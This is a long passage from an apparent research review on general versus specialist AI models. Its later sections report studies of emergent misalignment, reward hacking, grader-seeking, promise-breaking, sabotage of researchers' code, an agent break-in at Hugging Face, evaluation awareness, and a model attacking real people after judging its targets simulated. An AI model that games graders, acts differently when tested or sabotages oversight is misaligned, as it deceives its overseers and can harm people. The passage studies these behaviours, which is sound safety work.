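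In the notation used earlier, with B for the base checkpoint, the procedure is roughly:

specialists: Sₖ = R(B, Dₖ), for each domain k

generalist: G = R(distil(B; S₁, …, Sₙ), D₁ ∪ … ∪ Dₙ)

The specialists never reach the public, but the generalist depends on them.

Newer versions change how the student learns. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a student that writes its own answers while a specialist in the relevant domain grades every token. Actor-Mimic had earlier done the same by letting the student play. *Conflict-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation in Aligned Action Spaces for Cross-Game Generalization* (2026) applies the approach to browser games. It combines teachers from several games and tests the student on others, without any reinforcement learning on those games.

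Gato was criticized because the specialists had to come first. That criticism is weaker here because each new specialist covers a whole domain, so DeepSeek needed a handful rather than hundreds. Each one also starts from a model that already contains a lot of knowledge about that domain.

### One model or several?

When a general model is built from specialists, it isn't obvious whether the result is one model or several under one name. Some real systems resemble the switch between n specialists described earlier.

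The mildest is the mixture of experts. In many large networks, some layers contain a number of small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token:

output = Σ gᵢ(x) × Eᵢ(x), summed over the chosen experts

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ(x) is the weight the router gives it. DeepSeek-V3.2 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for any one token, which saves computation. Goldfeder and colleagues count this design as evidence for their view, because a seemingly general model does best by specialising internally.

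In a mixture-of-experts model, the router chooses experts again for every token in every mixture-of-experts layer, and the experts learn together in one training run. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) found no obvious pattern by topic in which experts Mistral's model used for different subjects. An expert in this sense is not a specialist in a subject such as mathematics or translation. The model is also saved as one set of weights, so it counts as one model under the definition used here.

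GPT-5 was a clearer case of several models sharing one name. When OpenAI released it in August 2025, "GPT-5" in ChatGPT meant a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them based on the kind of conversation, its difficulty, the tools needed and what the user asked for. Both models were general, and the router mostly chose how much reasoning a question needed rather than switching between specialists such as a chess program and a translator.

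Some contest entries combine several general models. At the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, while the best human team solved 11. Willison (2025) quotes the company's description of an "ensemble of general-purpose reasoning models", in which GPT-5 and an experimental model both wrote solutions. OpenAI had not trained any of these models for the contest. The perfect score was the group's result, and no single model in it would necessarily have achieved it alone.

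In April 2025 Meta announced that Llama 4 Maverick had taken second place on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The model on the leaderboard was an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation. The version that anyone could download later ranked 32nd. Both were general models that shared a name and most of their training, but a small amount of specialisation made a difference of about 30 places. People who read only the ranking could not have known that the second-place version was unavailable to them.

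### A general model as the recipe

A general model can also take the place of the training method and produce a specialist for each task. The controller in AutoPILOT is a small example. Luo and colleagues describe a larger one, in which four agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote 2,783 programs to control players in Minecraft. They defeated the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss, in about 27 hours from a random starting world. This was a single run on the easy setting, and the programs used a software interface instead of the screen and keyboard.

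Lehmann (2026), in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, tried something stranger, and asked language models to write the weights of neural networks directly, with no training at all. He used 20 families of puzzle games that nobody had published, so the models couldn't remember solutions. For each family:

1. The model received the game's source code, without any solver and without the levels reserved for testing.
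2. It had to produce a network that plays the game from the screen. It could calculate the weights by design, but a sandbox stopped it from training the network, searching for good weights or simulating the game.
3. It could revise its answer up to three times after seeing how the network did on the visible levels.
4. The finished network then played new levels by itself, with the language model out of the loop.

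In the main version, Lehmann fixed the network's design, with about 57,000 weights. In another, the models designed their own networks, and for comparison they also wrote ordinary Python programs. The best results came from GPT-6 Astra:

| Player | Success on new levels |
|---|---|
| Fixed network, weights written by Astra, no revision | 40% |
| Fixed network, weights written by Astra, with revision | 56% |
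| Astra's own network design and weights, with revision | 90% |
| Astra's Python program, with revision | 100% |
| Fixed network, trained on the visible levels by copying a solver | 11% |

Replaying the solution to the most similar visible level worked only 2.5% of the time, so Astra's written networks were responding to the screen. When Lehmann redrew familiar levels in a new style, their score fell by about 1 point, while the trained networks' score fell from 92% to 13%.

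That doesn't mean writing weights is better than training them, since Astra had read the rules, while the trained networks had seen only a few levels. When Lehmann trained the same network on the test levels too, it solved 90% of them. The design could therefore represent a good solution, but the visible levels weren't enough to find it.

What Astra and the other strong models wrote looks more like software than like an ordinary network. In the networks of their own design, 93% of the weights were exactly zero, and most of the rest were small whole numbers or powers of two. They built logic out of arithmetic. If x and y are each 0 or 1, then

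x AND y = x × y

NOT x = 1 − x

and with enough of these pieces a network can follow a rule such as "if the key is here and the door is shut, go to the door". Lehmann concludes that the models were writing programs in the form of networks. Models that couldn't write a working Python player for a game almost never managed to write a working network for it either.

Lehmann hoped that reinforcement learning could improve the networks, but in tests on six of the families it cut success on new levels from 50% to 1%. Random changes to the weights of about one part in ten million were enough to do serious damage. Astra's designs also solved only 1% of the new levels when given fresh random weights and trained in the ordinary way.

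Astra was still a general recipe in the same sense as DQN and AlphaZero. The same model, with the same instructions, produced a good specialist for nearly every family of games. It needed each game's source code, whereas DQN needed weeks of play, which is a big advantage only for games whose code is available. The specialists also avoid the slowness that made general models so bad at live games. Lehmann's Python players took less than a thousandth of a second to choose a move, while GPT-6.1 Sol needed about 19 seconds in RealtimeBench.

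## 2025 and 2026: what spreads from one task to another inside one model

DQN trains a separate network for each game, so training on Breakout doesn't affect the network that plays Pong. When tasks share one set of weights, what the network learns on one task, useful or harmful, can affect its behavior on the others.

Separate networks can still develop the same fault if their developers use the same flawed reward. An agent in a boat-racing game learned to drive in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Ten networks trained on ten racing games that award points this way might all learn to circle, but each would have to learn the trick separately. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with deliberate loopholes, which language models often learned to exploit. Unlike the racing networks, a language model uses the same weights for thousands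 of other tasks.

### Mathematics training and everything else

Developers train language models heavily on mathematics. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 publicly available reasoning models to see whether the benefit carries over to other tasks. Most of the models that did well in mathematics had not gained much elsewhere. Across models of different sizes and designs, the type of training best predicted transfer. Models trained by reinforcement learning usually kept or improved their other abilities, while those trained by supervised fine-tuning (imitating written solutions) often lost some of them.

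To check this, the researchers trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems. One copy imitated solutions by a larger model, after the researchers had thrown out those with wrong answers. Another wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right. The average scores on three groups of four tests were:

| Copy | Mathematics | Other reasoning (science, medicine, code, planning) | Tasks that need little reasoning |
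|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 instead of 51.0, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.)

Both copies got much better at mathematics and somewhat better at other reasoning, but their results differed on the group of tests in the last column. The copy trained by supervised fine-tuning fell from 69.2 to 42.3 on following instructions and from 35.7 to 2.3 on a test about made-up facts. The copy trained by reinforcement learning improved on all four tests in that group.

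Huan and colleagues summarise such results in a Transferability Index:

index = 100 × (average relative gain outside mathematics) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

For the reinforcement learning copy, the average gain was 52% on the tasks that need little reasoning and 176% in mathematics, which gives an index of about 29. This probably overstates the transfer, because a low starting score inflates a relative gain. Nearly nine-tenths of the 52% comes from CoQA, the test of conversational questions, where the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2. Without CoQA, the index would be about 5. The starting model had not yet been trained to answer questions as a chatbot should, so some of the rise may come from learning to give answers in the expected form. It is safer to conclude that reinforcement learning did not harm performance on these tasks, whereas imitation harmed it a lot.

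A likely reason is that reinforcement learning makes some of the model's own answers more probable, whereas imitation pulls the weights toward text the model would not have written. Huan and colleagues found that the model's next-word probabilities changed much more after imitation than after reinforcement learning. They also measured shifts in the network's internal activity, but these explain less. On tasks that need little reasoning, the shift was 38.2 for the copy whose scores collapsed and 36.9 for the copy whose scores rose.

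Supervised fine-tuning can still improve a model on new kinds of task, as it did for FLAN and T0, which were trained on many kinds at once. The copies in this experiment were trained only on mathematics, without the mix of domains that DeepSeek uses.

### Insecure code, hostile answers

Narrow training can also change how a model behaves toward people. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with insecure code and no warning about it. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On a set of questions they had selected, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. Some of those answers were in favour of AI ruling over people.

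They also trained two control copies. One learned to write secure code and stayed well behaved, so fine-tuning on code alone was not the cause. The other learned to write the same insecure code for users who said they needed it for a computer security class. It also stayed well behaved, so the insecure code can't be the whole explanation. The intent behind the code seems to matter, because slipping a security hole into a stranger's program is malicious in a way that supplying one for a class isn't. One explanation is that the training strengthens a malicious character that the model had already learned to imitate from earlier training text, and that this character would also express malicious views on subjects other than code.

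*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reviews follow-up work by other researchers, who produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports, and in three families of open models (Qwen, Llama and Gemma). The effect differs from a jailbreak, in which a user uses prompts to get around a model's safety training, because the affected models may still refuse a plainly harmful request.

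A single very small change to the network can be enough. Some of the follow-up experiments used a rank-1 adapter, which leaves a layer's weights W alone and adds one more term to the layer's output:

output = Wx + b(a · x)

Here x is the layer's input, and training adjusts only a and b, two lists of numbers. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, that adds 8,192 numbers to the nearly 17 million already there. A change can spread between tasks because any input that overlaps with a, whatever its subject, pushes the output in the direction b. If requests for code and questions about power both overlap with a, training on the code requests also changes the answers about power. A separate network for the second task, with its own weights, would be unaffected.

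Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) provide some direct evidence for this picture in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They compared how narrow fine-tuning shifts a model's internal activity on the training prompts and on unrelated test questions, and found moderate to high overlap between the shifts. Fine-tuning affected some questions far more than others, and they could partly predict which ones from the model's internal activity beforehand. They also tried different learning schedules, but found none that taught the narrow task equally well and led to better general behavior.

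### Learning to cheat

In those experiments, people wrote the bad examples. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that a model can produce them itself during reinforcement learning. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making the program exit early with a signal that every test had passed. Then they trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's training, chosen because they were vulnerable to these tricks.

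The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to misbehave in ways that training had not rewarded: it cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and tried to sabotage the researchers' own code when they had it work on that code. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chats, but much of the bad behaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

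The researchers got rid of most of the spread by telling the model during training that cheating on these tasks was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model kept cheating, but the other misbehaviour mostly disappeared. This fits the result for the copy of GPT-4o that wrote insecure code for a class. If the instructions permit cheating, it is no longer a betrayal, and learning to do it teaches the model little about how to act elsewhere. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes the technique as a partial remedy that can still leave undesirable effects on other tasks.

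### Working for the grader

*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes "reward hacking", which is taking unintended actions that happen to score well, from "reward-seeking", which is reasoning about what will score well and acting on it. Either can occur without the other. The circling boat hacked its reward but had no concept of reward. A language model might reason that it could rig some tests but that a grader would catch it, and so write honest code. This is reward-seeking without reward hacking, and someone looking only at the code would see nothing wrong.

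Reward-seeking could spread much further than a trick for passing programming tests, because nearly every training task has a grader. It is also hard to measure, since a model that wants to do what its developers intend and a model that wants a high score act alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research (an AI safety organisation) and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model takes to be true about its grader:

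1. They described an imaginary world in which the grader prefers one coding style, such as double quotation marks, and users prefer the opposite.
2. A language model turned each preference into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, memos and papers. The documents describe who likes what and never show an AI acting on it, so the model being tested can't simply copy the behaviour.
3. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
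4. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each used double quotation marks.

If p₁ is the rate when the grader prefers double marks and p₂ is the rate when users do, the measure is

gap = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preferences over the users'. The grader and users must want different things, because in trial runs with documents about only one party, models often inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing. A change in style then didn't show whose preferences they were following. To check the final method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for each version.

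They then applied it to checkpoints from an o3 training run that targeted only capabilities, with no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints leaned more toward the grader. Comparisons that didn't involve the grader, such as users against leadership, changed relatively little.

The most worrying result concerns honesty. The model had promised a supervisor something and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. In one set of documents the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other these were reversed. The rates of broken promises were:

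| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise were about 68 times higher in the left column than in the right, while the early checkpoint's were only about twice as high. The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time without any of the documents, so the documents didn't teach it to do this. Its responses to them showed that it would stop if it expected honesty to score better.

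Højmark and colleagues measured this in unreleased checkpoints, mostly on programming tasks, and they limit their claims to that kind of work. The effect may also depend on the training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This is evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't automatically produce reward-seeking, though one failed replication on a different model doesn't refute the o3 result.

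Training a model to cheat seems to push it further toward the grader's preference. A version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests shifted toward that preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. Meinke, one of the paper's authors, sees the same pattern in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, when OpenAI agents in an evaluation broke into that company's platform for sharing AI models. Meinke argues that their training can't have rewarded hacking Hugging Face, so the agents must have done it in pursuit of a high score. That explanation is plausible, but it is based on a single incident with no comparison group.

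### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

The experiments show that traits spread, but not which traits will spread. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* offers the general principle that training strengthens a pattern of thinking to the extent that the behaviour it produces gets the pattern selected. In December 2026, *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, put this kind of reasoning into mathematical form. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the separate pressures in training that make a trait more or less common.

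The Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, gives the flavour of such a calculation. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a separate paper, applies it to a language model. In simplified form:

change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) + average of (w × Δz)

Each possible answer has a trait score, z, which might record whether the answer starts by restating the question. The growth factor, w, is the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The selection term, Cov(w, z), is positive if answers with the trait tend to become more probable. The last term, transmission, covers changes in the trait score of an answer that itself stays the same.

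Suppose a model gives four answers with equal probability, and two of them restate the question. The average trait is 0.5. Training then changes the probabilities to 30% and 25% for the two that restate it, and 25% and 20% for the two that don't. The growth factors are 1.2, 1, 1 and 0.8, and

Cov(w, z) = (1.2 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.05

The share of answers that restate the question has risen from 50% to 55%, as the equation requires. Restating the question can become more common even if it does nothing to make an answer right, as long as it occurs more often in answers that score well for some other reason. A useless gene can spread in the same way by sitting next to a useful one.

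*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* tested this while training a model on school mathematics problems. The traits were features of the model's internal activity, and the researchers held each feature's scoring fixed, which removes the transmission term. Predictions from selection alone closely followed the measured changes. A feature's correlation with reward at the start indicated whether it would rise or fall, but not by how much. These measurements cover only one kind of training task, so they give little evidence of what the model would do on others.

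Van der Weij and colleagues' framework predicts that spreading a fixed amount of training compute over more kinds of task favours strategies that work in all of them, such as seeking reward. An earlier online post, *Physics of RL*, reached the same hypothesis with a toy model.

As a simplified example, suppose a developer can run 1,000 training steps, and each step multiplies the strength of any strategy that helped by 1.01. A local habit, which helps in only one task, starts out 1,000 times stronger than reward-seeking.

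- With one task, both strategies grow in all 1,000 steps, and the habit stays 1,000 times stronger.
- With ten tasks in one network, each local habit grows in only 100 steps, by a factor of 2.7. Reward-seeking grows in all 1,000, by a factor of about 21,000, and ends up nearly eight times stronger than any of the habits.
- With ten tasks and ten separate networks, each network gets 100 steps. Both strategies grow by 2.7 in each network, and the habit stays 1,000 times stronger.

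The last two cases use the same recipe, tasks and total compute, and differ only in weight sharing. In *Physics of RL*, too, enough variety lets reward-seeking become dominant even when it starts out very weak, and the weaker it is at the start, the more variety this takes.

Such models assume that, in every task, reward-seeking helps about as much as a local habit does. It might not, because thinking about graders takes effort and an AI model can guess wrong about what they want. Many harmless things, such as arithmetic and checking one's work, also help across tasks, so variety should favour them just as much. The mathematics results from Huan and colleagues may be an example. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward is only one of several things a model could pursue while scoring equally well in training, and describes it as far from certain that any of these motives will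 arise, especially if developers use inoculation prompting. Grader-following rose during o3's training, which is consistent with the prediction about variety but doesn't test it, since Højmark and colleagues compared earlier and later checkpoints of one run, not runs with more and fewer kinds of task.

### Whether separate copies would be safer

None of this work includes the comparison that would settle how much of the danger comes from sharing weights. Researchers would need to start with one base model and one set of flawed rewards, train one copy on all the tasks and a separate copy on each task, and then run all the same tests on every copy.

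The insecure-code experiment is the best guide for now, and it suggests that how far a fault spreads depends on what the starting weights already cover rather than on the number of tasks in training. The copy of GPT-4o that turned hostile had been fine-tuned on a single narrow task, much like a BERT copy that judges film reviews, but it could misbehave on many subjects because its starting weights covered them. If a company makes a separate copy of a general model for each job, a fault in one copy won't reach the others, but the faulty copy could still do harm far outside its job. A network trained from scratch on one Atari game has no such range of subjects for a fault to spread into. Ngo expected that an AI able to do the hardest jobs would also be able to do much that nobody had tested, and a fine-tuned copy of a general model can also have faults that nobody has tested for.

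The measured results link the spread of bad behaviour to the generality of a single model, if that generality includes breadth acquired in pretraining. The claim that training one network on more kinds of task makes it more likely to seek reward is still a prediction. If it is right, training separate copies on different tasks would have a safety advantage, even when every copy starts from the same general model.

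The recipe also adds to the risk. Training many specialists with one flawed grader can teach them all the same trick, and specialists made from one base checkpoint all inherit its faults. Methods like DeepSeek's can also pass faults from the specialists back to the general model. If the programming specialist has learned to cheat, some of the answers used to train the final model will be examples of cheating.

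## Situational awareness: whether a network trained on one task can have it

Late o3 checkpoints behaved differently depending on what they had read about their grader. To do this, a model needs some idea that it is an AI and that something is scoring it. Researchers call having and using this knowledge situational awareness. AlphaZero's chess play was also scored during training, but it is hard to see how the network could have learned that it was being scored.

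### Facts, self-location and use

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) set three conditions for situational awareness. The model must know in technical detail how developers train, test and release models like it, it must be able to recognise which of these stages it is in, and this knowledge must be self-locating. They explain the third condition with a story in which Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads a newspaper article about the actor Brad Pitt. If the article mentions that Pitt must take medicine every day, he won't look for the medicine until he realises he might be Pitt.

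To compare different kinds of network, it helps to group the conditions slightly differently and to add the resulting action:

- **Facts:** the network has information about AI systems, such as how companies test them.
- **Self-location:** it connects these facts to itself and its present situation.
- **Use:** it chooses an action because of both.

A language model might be trained on text describing how a certain safety test rewards refusals, recognise that it is taking this test, and refuse a request it would otherwise have granted.

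AlphaZero's Go network can't get the facts that situational awareness requires. Its input is 17 grids of 19 by 19 points, or 6,137 numbers, which record the stones in the latest eight positions and whose turn it is. Its only reward is the result of the game. If DeepMind had decided to delete any network that lost to last year's version, that decision would not have changed any board or result in training, so no amount of training could have taught the network about it.

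Some Atari games, such as Boxing, show their maker's name at the bottom of the screen. A network could use those pixels to recognise the game, but nothing it sees connects the pixels with a company.

Game networks have a limited form of self-location. One of the 17 grids in the Go network's input indicates which colour it is playing. An Atari network has to learn which object on the screen responds to its actions, and MuZero learns to predict what those actions will lead to. But this knowledge is about a colour or a paddle, and a network would need the missing facts to conclude "I am a network in training".

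Could a game network at least tell a test from training? If the positions in both come from the same distribution, so that

P(position | test) = P(position | training)

then the position carries no information about which one it is, and no network can do better than guess. In practice the distributions often differ. AlphaZero trained against itself, so its match against Stockfish probably produced some unusual positions. But training had never rewarded AlphaZero for treating such positions as a test, and its weights no longer changed by the time of the match. Use is the easy part for a game network, since it always acts on its inputs. It just has nothing of this kind to act on.

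### Organisms that played dead

Even programs much simpler than AlphaZero have learned to behave differently during a test. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects researchers' stories of evolving programs that surprised them. One comes from Charles Ofria, who worked with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves with occasional random mutations. Organisms that performed certain tasks could run their code faster and so replicate faster.

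Ofria wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations, without faster replication confusing the results. He paused the system at every mutation and measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

Replication rates stayed flat for a while and then began to rise, which should have been impossible. Ofria found that he had been giving the organisms the same inputs in every test. They had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop replicating, so the test showed no improvement. In their normal environment, they replicated faster than their ancestors.

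He then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal ones. This helped, but replication rates still rose, because the organisms now performed the tasks only some of the time. In a simple version, an organism performs a task with probability p. It passes a single test with probability 1 − p, and its later advantage is proportional to p, so its expected advantage is proportional to

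p(1 − p)

which is largest when p is one half. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and deleting, in real time, any organism that outpaced its ancestors.

Under a purely behavioural definition, the first group of organisms probably counts as situationally aware, because they behaved differently inside and outside the test and benefited from the difference. Someone who relied on Ofria's test would have been as wrong about them as about a clever model that deliberately deceived its testers. A program can therefore defeat a test without being general or knowing anything about AI.

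The organisms responded to particular inputs. Some mutant happened to stop copying itself when it received them, survived, and left descendants that did the same, and none of them needed any notion of a test. If Ofria had switched to a different set of fixed inputs, the organisms would presumably have replicated at full speed and the test would have detected them. Their descendants responded to random inputs by gambling in both environments, not by getting better at recognising tests.

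In Chollet's terms, evolution was the producer and each organism was a product. Evolution produced ways around two different tests, but neither trick would have helped an organism with an unfamiliar test. These tricks could evolve only because the tests determined which organisms survived. An evaluator who tests a Go network once, after training, puts no such selection pressure on it.

Neural networks can pick up accidental patterns in the same way. In another of the stories, researchers evolved networks that were supposed to learn which objects were food and which were poison. Food and poison always alternated, so the networks ignored the objects and reversed their response after each reward. Putting the objects in random order solved the problem.

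### Cotra's argument from broad training

A language model could handle an unfamiliar test if it understood what tests are. Ajeya Cotra argued in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) that broad training would lead to this understanding without anyone intending it. Cotra imagined a company that trains one model, Alex, to do scientific research. Alex first learns to predict text and video, then to imitate people working at a computer, and finally to earn rewards on many kinds of tasks, with people judging much of its work.

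Cotra described situational awareness as a spectrum, with the simple programs that control video game characters at the bottom. GPT-3 could state that it was a language model from OpenAI, given the right prompt, but couldn't consistently predict text about its own design and training. Mice may have some sense of themselves and of the people who handle them, and dogs seem to understand that stealing food is safer when nobody is looking. Schoolchildren can reason about their teachers in more detail. Cotra expected Alex to go further than any of these, and to understand its supervisors at least as well as a student who knows how a professor's politics affect grades.

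The argument depends on how much Alex could learn about its situation from training. Human ratings reflect what people notice and what they get wrong. The raters would probably tell Alex that it is an AI, because an assistant that knows this is more useful. Alex would also do machine learning research, and to do it well, it would need to understand how developers train models like it. Cotra thought that "I am a machine learning model" would be about as obvious to Alex as that dropped objects fall. Hiding all the evidence from Alex would make it much less useful.

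Breadth also affects whether a network can succeed by memorising. Cotra contrasted language models with game-playing networks such as AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, which arguably memorise many particular sequences of moves. A network that only has to predict the *New York Times*'s wedding announcements could also rely on memorisation. Predicting many kinds of text very accurately involves too much to memorise, so the network has to learn more general principles, including some about how people think.

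This account of how a model gets the facts is persuasive, but the content of the training seems to matter more than the number of tasks. Learning 57 Atari games instead of one teaches a network nothing more about AI companies. A network trained only to sort machine learning papers by subject would have many of the relevant facts despite its narrow task, but it might still have no reason to apply them to itself. Cotra's argument for self-location relies more on Alex's interaction with people, who treat it as an AI and reward it for answering as one.

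### Acting on facts from training documents

Berglund and colleagues tested one step in this argument, whether a model can act on something it has only read about. They invented seven chatbots, each with its own task. One, Pangolin, answers every question in German. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of the chatbots, without any examples of their answers, and asked it to reply as each chatbot would. The prompt named Pangolin but didn't mention German.

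When the training data repeated one description of each chatbot 300 times, GPT-3 got at most 6% of the answers right, against 2% before fine-tuning. The researchers attributed the difference to noise. With 300 different wordings of each description, it got 17%. Larger models generally did better in these tests. Even small models could learn to recall a description, but they were worse at acting on it.

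A harder version required combining facts from two kinds of document. One linked Pangolin to an invented company, Latent, and the other linked Pangolin to German. The prompt mentioned only Latent's assistant. The best model scored 9% across all the chatbots, though with one prompt GPT-3 answered in German most of the times it should have.

The researchers also tested whether such facts can help a model find a flaw in its reward. They trained LLaMA-7B, a small language model from Meta, by reinforcement learning to write film reviews, with

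reward = positivity of the review + 10 × (1 if it is in German, otherwise 0)

Positivity ranges from 0 to 1, so any review in German earns a higher reward than the most positive one in English. The prompts were in English, so a model was unlikely to discover this by trial and error alone. A control model given no information about Pangolin never did, and its reward levelled off at about 0.95. The model given that information was writing in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps, and its reward reached 9.16.

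A network trained only on a game has to find a loophole by chance before the reward can reinforce using it, whereas a language model may have already read where to look. The documents about graders in the o3 experiment worked in a similar way.

Berglund and colleagues stress that these are toy experiments. GPT-3 could already write German, and the prompts told it which chatbot to imitate, so it didn't have to work out that the facts applied to itself. The results therefore suggest that a model can use facts it has learned, but they don't test self-location, which the researchers thought models like GPT-3 had little of at the time.

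### Telling a test from real use

Later work tried to measure situational awareness itself, and *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes two important examples. Laine and colleagues (2024) built the Situational Awareness Dataset, which covers seven components. In one, called Stages, a model reads short excerpts and decides whether they come from a test or from real use. Needham and colleagues (2025) studied this component more closely, using nine leading models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources.

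The usual score is AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Suppose it rates two tests at 0.8 and 0.4, and two real conversations at 0.6 and 0.2. The test has the higher rating in three of the four possible pairs of a test and a real conversation, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The best scores Needham and colleagues found were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of models working as agents.

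Li and colleagues updated the method with newer tests and a wider range of real conversations. The 12 models they tested scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. They also found a flaw in the usual measurements, which is that the ratings depend partly on which model wrote the conversation. Every model judged conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 to be the most like real use, and differences between the writing models explained about 11% of the variation in the ratings. Some of the apparent skill at spotting tests can therefore come from recognising a writing style, which is a local cue like Ofria's fixed inputs.

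A high AUROC doesn't establish self-location either. The models read transcripts and answered a direct question about them. A small specialist model trained on labelled transcripts could also learn to sort them without any representation of itself as an AI, just as a copy of BERT learned to sort film reviews. The language models' scores are more impressive because the researchers only had to ask them the question, not train them on labelled transcripts. Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on what a model would notice without being asked.

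Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked inside six open models instead. They took 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt mentioned a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and averaged the differences in the network's internal activity:

direction = average of (activity for "real user" − activity for "AI evaluator")

They then measured how far other prompts pointed in this direction. At the best layer, this measure separated real conversations from test questions with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. In Olmo 3, the separation was already present after pretraining, became clearer after supervised fine-tuning, and changed little after that.

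This fits Cotra's expectation that much of the relevant knowledge comes from predicting text. But a model that has only been pretrained may only be separating two kinds of writing, since benchmark questions don't look much like ordinary chats. At least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness of being tested, and the internal measure barely predicted which answers did. When the researchers pushed the Olmo models' activity toward the "evaluator" side, signs of awareness in the answers rose by at most 0.7 points on a 0-to-3 scale for the smaller model and 0.2 for the larger.

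The leading models of late 2026 bring up testing on their own. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, describes this in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as intended. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts. These models are applying facts about testing to themselves, which the models in the Pangolin experiment never had to do.

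Every case behind the 96% figure was a test, so the figure doesn't show how well Mythos 5.2 can tell tests from real use. If the model also raised the possibility of being tested in 5% of real conversations, it would do so about 19 times as often in tests. If it did so in 90% of real conversations, raising the possibility would be almost no evidence that it was in a test. The model can also consider the possibility without believing it.

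Anthropic has looked for the last step, in which a model uses its awareness of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes results from the company's automated audits of its models. An investigator with access to the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge model rated whether awareness of the test had shaped a concrete choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. As cheema points out, the figure doesn't show whether these choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

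A model can also be wrong about its situation. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it would say that the attack would harm real people. This reasoning about simulation may therefore have been partly an excuse. Either way, the model knew a lot about testing but applied that knowledge badly. A Go network can't make this mistake because it has no concept of people outside the game.

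### Fine-tuned specialists and wordless generalists

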